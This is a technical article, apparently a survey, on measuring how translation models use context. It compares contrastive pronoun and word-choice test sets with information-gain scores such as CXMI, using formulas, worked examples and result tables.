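| *mouches* (flies) | feminine | *la* |
| *moucherons* (gnats) | masculine | *le* |
| *araignées* (spiders) | feminine | *la* |
| *papillons* (butterflies) | masculine | *le* |

The spiders and butterflies are deliberate mistranslations, which Bawden and colleagues included to test whether the model follows the French text rather than the English.

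A model that ignores the context has the same input in all four items, so its scores for the two candidates don't change and it always picks the same one. If it scores *le* higher, it gets the masculine items right and the feminine ones wrong, and the reverse if it scores *la* higher. Either way, it gets exactly two out of four right. The baseline of Bawden and colleagues showed this pattern, scoring 80 per cent on masculine pronouns, 20 per cent on feminine ones and 50.0 per cent overall. Their best model, which also translated the preceding sentence, reached 72.5 per cent.

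An exact floor also helps to check the experiment. A model that reads only the preceding English sentence should score exactly 50.0 per cent too, because the English never changes. Three such models did, but a fourth, which received the two English sentences as a single input, scored 52.0 per cent. The design shouldn't allow this, so either a few blocks depart from the pattern or something went wrong in the scoring.

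A companion set of 100 two-item blocks tests word choice. The French translation of "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" should contain *cher* (expensive) after an offer of £50 but *raide* (sharply sloping) after a question about someone's feet. The best model scored 57 per cent, against a floor of 50. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt list 70.0 per cent for a sentence-level model on this set, so their scoring presumably differed from the original.

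Hand-built sets are small, so their accuracy estimates are imprecise. With 200 independent items and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 12,000 items. Müller and colleagues also object that hand-picked examples introduce biases. In the pronoun blocks, for instance, the clue is always in the previous sentence, so a model gains nothing from looking further back.

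### Giving credit only for both answers

The blocks allow a stricter score than the accuracy that Bawden and colleagues reported. We can pair each feminine item with a masculine item from the same block, and give credit only if the model gets both right. Write *d(C)* for the model's preference for *la* over *le* in context *C*, measured as a difference in log-probability:

$$d(C) = \log P(\textit{la} \ldots \mid x, C) - \log P(\textit{le} \ldots \mid x, C)$$

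A model earns credit only if *d* is positive after *mouches* and negative after *moucherons*. A model that ignores the context has the same *d* in both cases, so it can't meet both conditions. It gets half of the single items right, but its joint score is zero.

Choosing at random doesn't help much either. If a model picks *le* with probability *p* regardless of the preceding noun, it gets the masculine item right with probability *p* and the feminine one with probability 1 − *p*. It gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent.

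We can estimate how often the best model got both items in a pair right. It got 100 per cent of the masculine singular items right and 40 per cent of the feminine singular ones, so it got both right in 40 per cent of the singular pairs. In the plural, it scored 90 and 36 per cent, which puts the joint score between 26 and 36 per cent. The overall joint score is therefore between 33 and 38 per cent, which is much less impressive than 72.5 but still better than random guessing. The joint score and the score on individual items are closer together near the top of the scale. The 97 per cent that GPT-4o reached on matched items in the study by Ataee and colleagues implies a joint score of at least 94 per cent, since each wrong answer affects only one pair.

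ContraPro can't be scored this way, because each of its sentences comes with a single context. In a balanced set, a fixed preference for one pronoun doesn't help on average, but we can't tell whether the model would have chosen the same pronoun in a different context. A correct pair shows that the model's choice changed with the context, but not which words of the context it used. In the block about flies, for example, the French context also contains *une autre* or *un autre* ("another one"), so the model could infer the gender without using the noun.

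Joint credit can also be too strict. Suppose a model strongly prefers *le* and gives these scores, again invented and in bits:

| Candidate | After *mouches* (feminine) | After *moucherons* (masculine) |
|---|---|---|
| With *la* | −10.5 | −12.0 |
| With *le* | −9.5 | −8.5 |

The candidate with *le* scores higher in both columns, so the joint score is zero. But *d* is −1.0 after *mouches* and −3.5 after *moucherons*, so the feminine noun moved the model 2.5 bits towards *la*, which wasn't enough to overcome its prior preference for *le*.

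### Keeping the target and changing the context

Reading the same table by rows gives another test, in which the target stays fixed and the context varies. The candidate with *la* is 1.5 bits more probable after *mouches* than after *moucherons*, and the one with *le* is 1.0 bit more probable after *moucherons*. Both differences are in the right direction, so this test detects an influence of context that the contrastive rule misses.

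Comparing the same sentence under two contexts removes the model's prior, since the words are identical, but general effects of the contexts no longer cancel. A context that is longer or closer in topic to the target may raise the probability of both candidates. The two contexts should therefore be as similar to each other as the two candidates are in an ordinary contrastive item.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to English modal verbs. "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation, if Alex's parents won't let him skip school, or an inference, if his bed is empty in the morning. The researchers took 160 short passages from a neurolinguistics experiment, 40 for each of the two senses of "must" and of "may". In each passage, a context sentence sets up one of the senses, and the sequence containing the modal is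 the same for both. The researchers compared the modal's surprisal (its negative log-probability) after each kind of context.

For the three larger models tested, "must" was more predictable after contexts about obligation, and "may" was more predictable after contexts about what is possibly true. These are also the more frequent senses in general English text, where about 84 per cent of uses of "must" express obligation and 83 per cent of uses of "may" express possibility. Four small models, trained on either speech to children or a similar amount of Wikipedia text, showed no clear preference.

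These results show what the models expect, but not whether they are right. "Must" is correct in both contexts, so higher surprisal in one of them isn't an error. To measure how well the models told the senses apart, Başar and colleagues instead compared a model's internal representation of the modal with its average representation for each sense. GPT-2 identified the sense in 96 per cent of the passages with "may" and 97 per cent of those with "must". A fixed-target test can measure correctness only if one of the contexts makes the target wrong, as *moucherons* does for *la*.

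### Later test sets

In *Document-level Neural MT*, Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2020) adapted ContraPro's method to French. Their set has 14,000 items, 3,500 each for *il*, *elle*, *ils* and *elles*. The wrong variant changes the gender of the pronoun and of any adjectives and participles that agree with it. They lacked a good French coreference resolver, so they ran one on the English side only and required the aligned French noun to match the pronoun's gender. They also dropped items in which the noun was more than five sentences away from the pronoun.

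Each item has only one wrong variant, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The noun is in the same sentence in 5,986 of the items, a much larger share than in ContraPro. A model that gets these right and guesses on the rest scores 71.4 per cent, by the same calculation as before. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt measured 71.6 per cent for a sentence-level model, so a score of 75 per cent would be poor on this set but quite good on ContraPro.

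| Pronoun set | Items | Guessing | Perfect within the sentence, guessing elsewhere | Measured without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bawden and colleagues, English–French | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| ContraPro, English–German | 12,000 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 44–50% |
| Lopes and colleagues, English–French | 14,000 | 50% | 71.4% | 71.6% |

The newer ctxPro, by Wicks and Post, pairs English with seven languages (French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish). Besides pronouns that stand for things, its rules find forms of address, auxiliaries that stand alone, and nouns whose case depends on a missing verb. For translation into English, they find pronouns that could mean a person or a thing. In a manual check of 100 English–French pronoun items, 92 were correct and three were doubtful. Wicks and Post wanted to test what a system writes, so they did not supply wrong variants.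 They count a translation as correct if it contains the expected word.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) have since turned ctxPro back into a contrastive set. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* uses it alongside ContraPro and the larger French set to study four open language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers made each wrong variant by replacing the expected word with the expected word from another item for the same phenomenon. A model can reject the replacement without context if it doesn't fit the sentence grammatically, so they adjusted the number of variants to keep the test difficult. Adding variants lowers the score from guessing but doesn't make an ungrammatical variant harder to reject.

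## How are the two scores related, and do they agree in practice?

Information gain compares the log-probability of one target with and without the context, while a contrastive item compares the log-probabilities of two or more targets given the context. Because both use the same log-probabilities, we can write one score in terms of the other and see what each doesn't measure.

### The identity that joins them

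Write *g(y)* for the pointwise gain of a target *y*. By definition, the log-probability of *y* with the context is its log-probability without the context plus *g(y)*. The same is true of a wrong variant *y′*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y' \mid x, C)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y' \mid x)} + g(y) - g(y')$$

The left side is the log-odds of the correct target over the wrong one when the model has the context. The model passes the item if it is positive for every wrong variant. The first term on the right is the prior, the same log-odds without the context. The other two terms make up the relative gain, how much more the context raises the log-probability of the correct target than that of the wrong one. CXMI is the average of *g(y)* alone, so it includes neither the prior nor *g(y′)*.

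The identity requires no assumptions about language, but all four probabilities must come from the same model. Müller and colleagues trained their baselines and their context-aware models separately. Their Transformer without context scored 47 per cent on ContraPro, and one that also received the preceding sentence in both languages scored 49. The context-aware model did ten points better when *es* was correct and two points worse for each of the other pronouns. The two models evidently differ in how much they favour *es*, so the two-point overall improvement doesn't measure relative gain alone.

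### What a context can do to one pronoun

In the training data of Müller and colleagues, *es* accounts for 70 per cent of the three pronouns, *sie* for 18 and *er* for 12. Suppose a model gives the pronouns exactly these probabilities without context, and that the rest of the sentence scores the same whichever pronoun it contains. Here are four things the context could do, with gains and log-odds in nats:

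| Correct pronoun | *es* / *sie* / *er* with context | Gain of the correct pronoun | Log-odds over the strongest rival, without → with context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sie* | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | +0.51 | −1.36 → −0.69 | fail |
| *es* | 0.70 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.00 | +1.36 → +1.36 | pass |
| *sie* | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | +1.20 | −1.36 → +0.69 | pass |
| *es* | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | −0.34 | +1.36 → +0.51 | pass |

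In the top row, the context raises the probability of *sie* from 0.18 to 0.30, a gain of 0.51 nats, and lowers that of *es* from 0.70 to 0.60, a gain of −0.15 nats. The relative gain is 0.66 nats, but *sie* was 1.36 nats behind without the context, so *es* still scores higher. A researcher who looked only at contrastive accuracy would conclude that the context had no effect on this item.

When *es* is correct and nothing changes, the model passes without using the context. Maka and colleagues describe contrastive evaluation as assessing whether a model effectively uses contextual information, but an item like this gives no evidence of that. The bottom row fits their description even less well, because the context makes the correct answer less likely and the model still passes, since that answer started with a large enough lead to stay ahead.

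Only the context that raises *sie* to 0.60 gives a clear gain and turns a failure into a pass. Without context, the model would get the two *es* items right and the two *sie* items wrong. With context, it gets three of the four right, and its average gain is 0.34 nats. The rise from 50 to 75 per cent is more informative than the 75 per cent alone, because it excludes passes the model would have achieved without context.

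The lower a pronoun's prior, the more relative gain it needs. *Sie* has to gain more than 1.36 nats on *es*, a roughly fourfold improvement in its odds, and *er* needs more than 1.76 nats, or nearly sixfold. Context should therefore raise accuracy mainly on the rarer pronouns, as it did in the study by Müller and colleagues. Between their recurrent baseline and their best context-aware model, accuracy rose by 28 points on *er* items and 17 on *sie* items, but by only two on *es* items, where the baseline was already right 85 per cent of the time.

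A context can also produce a gain without helping the model to discriminate. Suppose that without context, *es*, *sie* and *er* have probabilities of 0.35, 0.09 and 0.06, and other words, such as *das* ("that"), share the remaining half. A preceding sentence might make it obvious that a pronoun comes next and double all three, to 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. Every pronoun then has a gain of 0.69 nats, so the relative gain is zero. If *sie* is correct, the model fails both with and without the context, although the gain is larger than in the top row of the table. The context helped the model predict a pronoun but gave no information about gender.

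### How the average hides a large effect

A gain of 1.20 nats means that the correct pronoun has become more than three times as probable. But CXMI averages over all the words of a text, and few of them are pronouns that need context. In the TED talks that Mohammed and Niculae used, such pronouns make up 0.44 per cent of the words. If every one of them gained 1.20 nats and no other word changed, the average gain would be:

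$$0.0044 \times 1.20 \approx 0.005 \text{ nats per word}$$

The same effect comes to about 0.10 nats per sentence, or 0.005 nats per word, since the test set has 180 of these pronouns in 2,271 sentences. If the longer input made all the other words only 0.5 per cent less probable, the average gain would fall to zero, even though the model had learned to choose its pronouns well.

How much the average changes therefore depends on the text. Mohammed and Niculae also ran the tagger over ContraPro, including the context sentences, and it marked 2.4 per cent of the words as pronouns of this kind. A gain of 1.20 nats on each of these pronouns would add 0.029 nats per word, more than five times as much. *Evaluation and Large-scale Training for Contextual Machine Translation* (2024) similarly reports that scores of overall translation quality work best on texts dense in contextual phenomena.

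Contrastive accuracy avoids dilution because each item tests the word in question. However, it doesn't measure how context affects the other words, including any that the model predicts less well with context.

### When choosing among candidates does measure information

Under certain conditions, picking the correct candidate from a set does amount to measuring an information gain. The result comes from research on training neural networks. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained networks to recognise which of several candidates really followed a given stretch of speech, text or image. The other candidates were random draws from the data as a whole, which statisticians call the marginal distribution. With *K* candidates, an ideal guesser would assign candidate *i* this probability of being the real one:

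$$P(i \text{ is real}) = \frac{P(y_i \mid C) \, / \, P(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(y_j \mid C) \, / \, P(y_j)}$$

The logarithm of each ratio is a pointwise gain. The guesser divides by *P(y<sub>i</sub>)* because the wrong candidates are random draws. A common candidate is more likely to be the real one, but it is also more likely to be drawn as a wrong one, and the two effects cancel.

Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, rearrange this formula to recover the gain itself:

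$$g(y_i) = \log P(i \text{ is real}) + \log Z$$

*Z*, the sum in the denominator, is the same for every candidate in the set, so the guesser's probabilities rank the candidates by gain. These probabilities can't be compared between sets, because *Z* changes with the candidates.

For the context that raised *sie* from 0.18 to 0.30, the ratios are 1.67 for *sie*, 0.86 for *es* and 0.83 for *er*. If the set contains each pronoun once, the ideal guesser gives *sie* a probability of about 50 per cent and the others about 25 per cent each. It therefore picks the correct pronoun, using the same probabilities with which the model fails the contrastive test.

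In translation the model also has a source sentence, so we have to choose the wrong candidates more carefully. In *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) split the information from two inputs into what the first supplies and what the second adds. To measure only what the second adds, we have to draw the wrong candidates from the distribution given the first input, which here means the possible translations of the same English sentence. If we used random German sentences, the guesser could reject nearly all of them by looking at the English, and the result would mix information from the source with information from the context.

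Their formulas also imply that, unlike CXMI, such a choice has an upper limit on the average information it can register. This limit is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 1.10 nats for three and 0.69 for two.

### Why hand-picked variants break the link

Each ContraPro item contains *er*, *sie* and *es* exactly once, rather than wrong variants drawn at random, so the presence of *es* among the candidates is no evidence of how common it is. The guesser's best strategy then depends on how often each pronoun is correct. If correct answers occurred in their natural proportions, the guesser should choose the pronoun that is most probable given the source and context.

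In the blocks by Bawden and colleagues, by contrast, each pronoun is correct half of the time for any one English sentence. By Bayes' rule, the best choice is then the pronoun with the larger gain, if the contexts are typical of those in which each pronoun occurs. But the usual scoring rule also includes the model's prior, so a model that gives *le* a much higher probability without context can still fail.

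In *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020) studied training image networks with wrong candidates deliberately chosen to be hard to tell from the real one. Choosing candidates arbitrarily can break the guarantee that the score stays below the true mutual information. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the candidates come from a restricted region near the real one but keep their original relative frequencies. The variants in a contrastive test set are close to the reference, but their makers don't keep those frequencies. Accuracy also depends only on which candidate came first, so 58 per cent on ContraPro can't be converted into nats.

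Even with random draws, a language model may not behave like the ideal guesser. Woodrow and Piech tested this with word associations, in which people had named the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94 per cent of people answered "push", a word that makes up only 0.05 per cent of all answers, so the pair has a pointwise mutual information of 7.54 nats. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 five candidate answers, with the wrong ones drawn from the marginal distribution, and asked it to divide the probability among them. Over 500 pairs, the rank correlation between the model's answers and the true pointwise mutual information was 0.22. It rose to 0.71 when they subtracted an estimate of how common each answer is overall.

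The model's scores seem to have reflected how likely each answer was, not that likelihood divided by how common the answer was. Differences in *Z* between the candidate sets probably lowered the correlation too. On another task, which had just three labels and where general frequency hardly affected the ranking, the correlation was 0.78 with or without the correction.

Woodrow and Piech also allowed the model to put probability on "other", meaning any answer not in the list. With a closed list, the probabilities of the listed answers must add up to one, which is why a contrastive test cannot detect a context that doubles the probability of all three pronouns. For word associations, where the list held only five of some 10,000 possible answers, adding "other" raised the correlation with the human answer frequencies from 0.21 to 0.45. It made no difference for the three labels, because they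 already covered every possibility.

### Dropping the prior

If the prior can make a model fail, what happens when we leave it out? Sugiyama and Yoshinaga (2020), in *Context-aware Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, provide a test. They built an English–Russian system that scores each candidate translation in two parts:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log \frac{P(y \mid C)}{P(y)}$$

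The first part comes from a sentence-level translation model and serves as the prior. The second comes from a Russian language model and is the gain a sentence receives from the preceding Russian sentences. This is nearly the decomposition above, except that the language model is not conditioned on the English, so its gain only approximates *g(y)*.

They evaluated the parts separately on 6,000 contrastive items covering four phenomena. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

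| Choose the candidate with the highest … | Reference to persons | Consistent word choice | Noun forms after an omission | Omitted verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability without context | 50.0 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 27.0 |
| combined score | 86.9 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| gain only | 96.8 | 97.8 | 75.8 | 90.6 |

On three of the four phenomena, the gain did better alone than combined with the prior. The difference was largest for omitted verbs, where the prior was correct in only 27 per cent of cases. Sugiyama and Yoshinaga explain that every candidate is a valid translation in some context, so one can answer the items without translating. As a result, the gain is a good guide on such a test, but a Russian language model with no access to the English can score above 90 per cent.

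The prior is necessary in real translation. When the researchers used the combined score to choose each word of a translation, contrastive accuracy improved but BLEU fell. They traced the problem to words that are extremely unlikely without context. If the context raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its gain is 4.6 nats, but it is still almost certainly the wrong word. The researchers had to flatten the probabilities before adding the gain.

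Another of their checks supports the idea that the gain isolates the effect of context. For about 4,000 sentence pairs, they computed the gain of the English sentence from its English context and the gain of the Russian sentence from its Russian context. The two gains were clearly correlated, and most were positive. This pattern disappeared when the contexts were chosen at random. The sentences' probabilities given the context stayed correlated even with random contexts, because a common sentence in English tends to be common in Russian too.

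### The correlation found in 2021

*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* compared the two scores item by item. For each contrastive item, the researchers recorded the information gain of the reference and whether the model chose correctly only with context (1 if so, 0 otherwise). They then computed the correlation between these two values for their pretrained models.

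On ContraPro, the correlation was 0.365 with one sentence of context and between 0.366 and 0.367 with two to four. On the French sets by Bawden and colleagues, it was 0.315 for pronouns and 0.206 for word choice. The relationship is statistically significant but loose. Squaring the coefficients shows that the gain accounts for about 13 per cent of the variance on ContraPro and 4 per cent on French word choice. These figures somewhat understate the relationship, because a correlation with a yes-or-no variable usually can't reach 1. The maximum would be about 0.8 if the gains followed a normal distribution.

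The identity explains why the match is imperfect. The yes-or-no variable is 0 for an item the model would have got right without the context, even if the context raised the correct pronoun's probability from 0.70 to 0.95. It is also 0 when the probability of *sie* rises to 0.30 but *es* remains more likely. The gain also covers the whole sentence, so changes in the probabilities of the other words add noise.

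The identity also makes some correlation almost inevitable, since both variables come from the same probabilities. An answer can change from wrong to right only if the correct target gains more than the wrong one that had scored higher. The 2021 paper takes the result as support for the claim that CXMI captures context use to some extent, which is fair, but the result isn't independent confirmation.

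Another comparison comes from word dropout, the masking of source words in training, which raised CXMI. The researchers measured contrastive accuracy on separate models trained with a fixed amount of context. The table gives the results, averaged over three training runs, for models that received the preceding sentence in both languages:

| Test set | Small model, no masking | Small model, a fifth masked | Pretrained model, no masking | Pretrained model, a fifth masked |
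|---|---|---|---|---|
| German pronouns (ContraPro) | 61.1% | 65.5% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| French pronouns | 72.2% | 74.0% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| French word choice | 51.0% | 52.5% | 64.3% | 64.0% |

For the small models, accuracy rose along with CXMI on all three sets. For the pretrained models, accuracy improved only on French pronouns, by 2.8 points, or about six of the set's 200 items. When the pretrained model had only the preceding French sentence as context, masking lowered its pronoun accuracy from 86.8 to 85.7 per cent. So the two scores agree where there was much room for improvement, but there is little sign of agreement in the stronger models.

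### Three models with both scores

Mohammed and Niculae published both CXMI and contrastive accuracy for the same models. For each of two language pairs, English–German and English–French, they trained three small Transformers on TED talks:

- A sentence-level model saw only single sentences in training.
- A concatenation model read the context and the current sentence as one long input.
- A multi-encoder model had separate components for the source context, the current sentence and the target context.

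The last two received between zero and five preceding sentences in training. For the tests on TED talks, the context consisted of the five preceding source sentences and the model's own translations of them. As a control, the researchers replaced this context with an equal number of random tokens from the vocabulary. They measured contrastive accuracy on ContraPro for German and on the set by Lopes and colleagues for French.

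| Model | CXMI, random tokens | CXMI, true context | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German** | | | | |
| Sentence-level | −2.980 | −2.100 | 42% | 47% |
| Concatenation | −0.320 | +0.014 | 45% | 58% |
| Multi-encoder | −0.002 | −0.002 | 43% | 43% |
| **French** | | | | |
| Sentence-level | −2.950 | −1.840 | 76% | 81% |
| Concatenation | −0.320 | +0.006 | 76% | 85% |
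| Multi-encoder | +0.002 | +0.002 | 76% | 75% |

The two scores agree in direction for the concatenation model. Its CXMI is barely above zero, but context raised its accuracy by 13 points in German and nine in French. For the multi-encoder model, both scores show little effect from context. Its French CXMI is +0.002, which is too small for its sign to mean much. Mohammed and Niculae's rule of looking at the sign would imply that context helped, but random tokens produced the same value and accuracy fell by a point.

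The two scores conflict for the sentence-level model. Adding context made the reference translations far less probable, but the model chose the correct pronoun more often.

### What the CXMI values are measured in

Mohammed and Niculae don't state the unit of their CXMI values. The 2021 formula averages over sentences. If their values do too, the −2.10 would be spread over about 18 words, the average sentence length in the German test set, and each word would be only about 11 per cent less probable. So small a change seems hard to reconcile with a fall in BLEU from 23.2 to 3.5.

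If the values are averages per token, in nats, each token became about eight times less probable (four times if the values are in bits), which fits the collapse much better. An average per token therefore seems much more likely, though the argument isn't conclusive, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes when translating, whereas for CXMI it always continues from the reference.

On this reading, the concatenation model's +0.014 means that German tokens became about 1.4 per cent more probable on average (1 per cent if the unit is bits), or roughly a quarter of a nat per sentence. This gain is small, but it is larger than the 0.005 nats that context-dependent pronouns could contribute by tripling in probability, so much of it must come from other words unless the pronouns gained well over 1.20 nats each.

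### Why the sentence-level model improved on pronouns

The identity allows accuracy to improve even when the gain is large and negative. At −2.10 nats per token, an 18-word reference loses about 38 nats. The wrong variants differ only in the pronoun, so they lose nearly as much, and most of the loss cancels in the comparison. The small difference that remains decides the item. If the preceding sentences lower the probability of the wrong pronoun slightly more than that of the right one, the model can pass even though those sentences make the whole reference much less probable. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which the context doubled the probability of all three pronouns.

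The conflict is also less certain because the two scores come from different texts, CXMI from TED talks and accuracy from film subtitles. Sentences average about 8.5 words in the German subtitle set and 18 in the talks, so six sentences come to about 51 words in the subtitles and 108 in the talks. A model trained on single sentences from talks would have had some inputs of 50 words in its training data but very few of 100. The added context may therefore have disturbed it much less on ContraPro, and its CXMI there might be far closer to zero.

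Another result from Mohammed and Niculae shows how much the text matters. They had each model translate both texts and used the pronoun tagger to compute an F-measure for its output. The German results were as follows:

| Model | TED talks | ContraPro |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, no context | 62 | 39 |
| Sentence-level, with context | 38 | 45 |
| Concatenation | 60 | 48 |
| Multi-encoder | 61 | 40 |

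Context lowered the sentence-level model's score by 24 points on the talks and raised it by six on ContraPro's subtitles. The measure and the model were the same, so the conflict between CXMI and accuracy may come as much from the texts as from the scores. The concatenation model scored higher than the model without context only on ContraPro. It scored slightly lower on the talks, which Mohammed and Niculae attribute to the talks containing few of the pronouns that ContraPro tests. They found no clear differences between the models trained with context and the one that translated single sentences in consistent word choice or formality, which neither text was meant to test.

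### What random context and attribution add

Replacing the true context with random tokens separates the models more clearly than CXMI with the true context does. In German, it lowered the concatenation model's CXMI from +0.014 to −0.320 and its BLEU from 23.3 to 20.2. In French, the model's BLEU fell from 35.6 to 27.9. The multi-encoder model's results were practically the same whatever the context. Mohammed and Niculae treat a difference between true and random context as evidence that a model uses the true one.

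By that standard, the sentence-level model also uses its context, because its CXMI was lower with random tokens (−2.98) than with real sentences (−2.10). Both kinds of context made its predictions worse. However, the model may handle real sentences better simply because they resemble its training data more than random tokens do.

To find out whether the models relied on the right part of the context, Mohammed and Niculae used ALTI+, a method that traces how much each input word contributes to an output word through the layers of a Transformer. They applied it to the pronouns in items where the noun was one to five sentences back:

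| Model | Noun, German | Whole context, German | Noun, French | Whole context, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, with context | 1.69% | 89.71% | 3.57% | 84.38% |
| Concatenation | 2.86% | 78.09% | 2.59% | 76.19% |
| Multi-encoder | 0.07% | 2.36% | 0.25% | 3.07% |

The multi-encoder model relied almost entirely on the current sentence, which fits its flat accuracy and its CXMI of about zero. In German, the sentence-level model relied more on the context as a whole than the concatenation model did, but less on the noun. In French, it relied more on the noun than the concatenation model did but was less accurate (81 per cent against 85). Mohammed and Niculae want attribution and accuracy measured separately because of results like this.

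Five of the six sentences are context, so a model that spread its attribution evenly over sentences of equal length would give the context 83 per cent. At 8.5 words per sentence, one English noun and its German counterpart are about 2 per cent of the input, so the concatenation model's 2.86 per cent is only slightly more than an even spread would give. Although the contrast with the multi-encoder model is large, the figures are weak evidence that the concatenation model singles out the noun.

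An automatic tool had identified the nouns, so Mohammed and Niculae repeated the French analysis on 5,961 items for which people had marked the words they used to choose the pronoun. These words received 1.25 per cent of the attribution in the sentence-level model, 1.03 per cent in the concatenation model and 0.53 per cent in the multi-encoder model. The models rank in the same order as with the automatic labels, but the differences are much smaller.

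The authors prefer the single-encoder design on this evidence, but they tested only one multi-encoder model and caution that others might use context better. The 2021 experiments suggest that training also matters. In those experiments, a multi-encoder model scored 42.9 per cent on ContraPro, no better than the 43.0 per cent of its baseline without context. When the researchers masked a fifth of the source words in training, the same design scored 47.6 per cent.

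## What else can raise or lower an information gain?

An information gain compares a model's scores in two conditions, so anything that makes the model better or worse in only one of them changes the result. The model can therefore show a gain from a context that contains no information about the target, or no gain from an informative one.

### Splitting the gain into information and error

The formula CXMI = *I* + *D<sub>A</sub>* − *D<sub>B</sub>* makes this precise. To derive it, write *P* for the true distribution of translations, meaning how often competent translators would produce each one. The cross-entropy of the model without context splits into two parts:

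$$H_A(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_A(y \mid x)}\right] = H(Y \mid X) + D_A$$

*H(Y | X)* is the true entropy, the uncertainty that even a perfect model would have. *D<sub>A</sub>* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, averaged over the sources. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Similarly, the cross-entropy with context is *H(Y | X, C) + D<sub>B</sub>*. Subtracting this from the cross-entropy without context gives *I + D<sub>A</sub> − D<sub>B</sub>*, where *I*, the conditional mutual information, is the difference between the two true entropies.

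Suppose that German translators use *es*, *sie* and *er* in 70, 18 and 12 per cent of cases, and that a certain context has no bearing on the choice. With this context, the model assigns exactly these probabilities. Without it, the model is in a condition it seldom met in training and gives each pronoun one third. Its error is then:

$$D_A = 0.70 \ln \frac{0.70}{0.333} + 0.18 \ln \frac{0.18}{0.333} + 0.12 \ln \frac{0.12}{0.333} \approx 0.29 \text{ nats}$$

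The useless context earns a gain of about 0.3 nats. The table sets this case beside two others, all in nats:

| Context | *I* | *D<sub>A</sub>* | *D<sub>B</sub>* | CXMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, but the model does badly without it | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Useful, but the model reads it badly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Useful, and the model is equally imperfect in both conditions | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

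The top and bottom rows have the same CXMI for different reasons. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two such bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

They also show how large the error can be. Using separately trained models, they estimated that the two sides of an English–German sentence pair share 54.72 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value was zero, the estimate was −2.64 bits. That error is small relative to 54.72 bits, but preceding sentences supply far less information than the source does. The gains that Honda and colleagues measured for preceding sentences were all below 1 per sentence, so an error of 2.64 bits would hide such gains.

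### Models that have learned to expect context

A model that always had context in training is a poor context-free baseline, because *D<sub>A</sub>* is large. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found evidence that the baseline also depends on what the training context contains. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the question's subject.

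When the test documents supported the correct answer, models trained with eight relevant documents did better on new questions than models trained with irrelevant documents. They did significantly worse when they had no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. They still did worse without useful documents when the test input had the same format as the irrelevant-document training, so an unfamiliar format can't fully explain the gap. The researchers think a model needs to store less knowledge in its parameters when the training documents already contain the answer.

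These results are accuracies, but log-probabilities would probably follow the same pattern. If so, training with relevant documents would raise *D<sub>A</sub>* and lower *D<sub>B</sub>*, and both changes would increase the gain even though the test documents contained no more information than before. The larger gain would correctly reflect the model's greater dependence on its context, but it wouldn't measure how much information the context contains.

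Format alone can also raise the information gain. If every training example began with a document and a separator, adding even an irrelevant document restores the layout the model was trained on, which may make the reference more probable.

One way to avoid a poor baseline is to construct it from the model's predictions with context. For a given source, we average these predictions over the contexts in which that source occurs:

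$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{C \mid x}\left[P_B(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

*ML-PWS* (2025) estimates the information between experimental time series, such as a stimulus and a nerve cell's response. The paper proves that the expected gain measured against this kind of average never exceeds the true information, so a useless context has an expected gain of zero or less. A separately trained baseline has no such guarantee, and it led to an overestimate in one of the paper's benchmarks.

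The method is hard to apply to translation because most sentences occur only once in a corpus. A short question like "Is it locked?" might appear in many dialogues, but for a longer sentence the researcher would have to borrow contexts from other sentences, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Context as noise in training

The two studies from 2019 and 2020 that traced BLEU gains to regularisation or noise both compared context-aware models with separately trained sentence-level models.

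In *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*, the context was the preceding English sentence. It raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.5 for Italian and from 28.9 to 30.3 for German. Native-level speakers then inspected every sentence whose translation had improved by an automatic measure of editing effort:

| Apparent cause | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, such as a pronoun and its noun | 21 | 2 |
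| Word choice that fits the topic | 66 | 33 |
| No cause visible in the context | 292 | 1,211 |
| All improved sentences | 379 | 1,246 |

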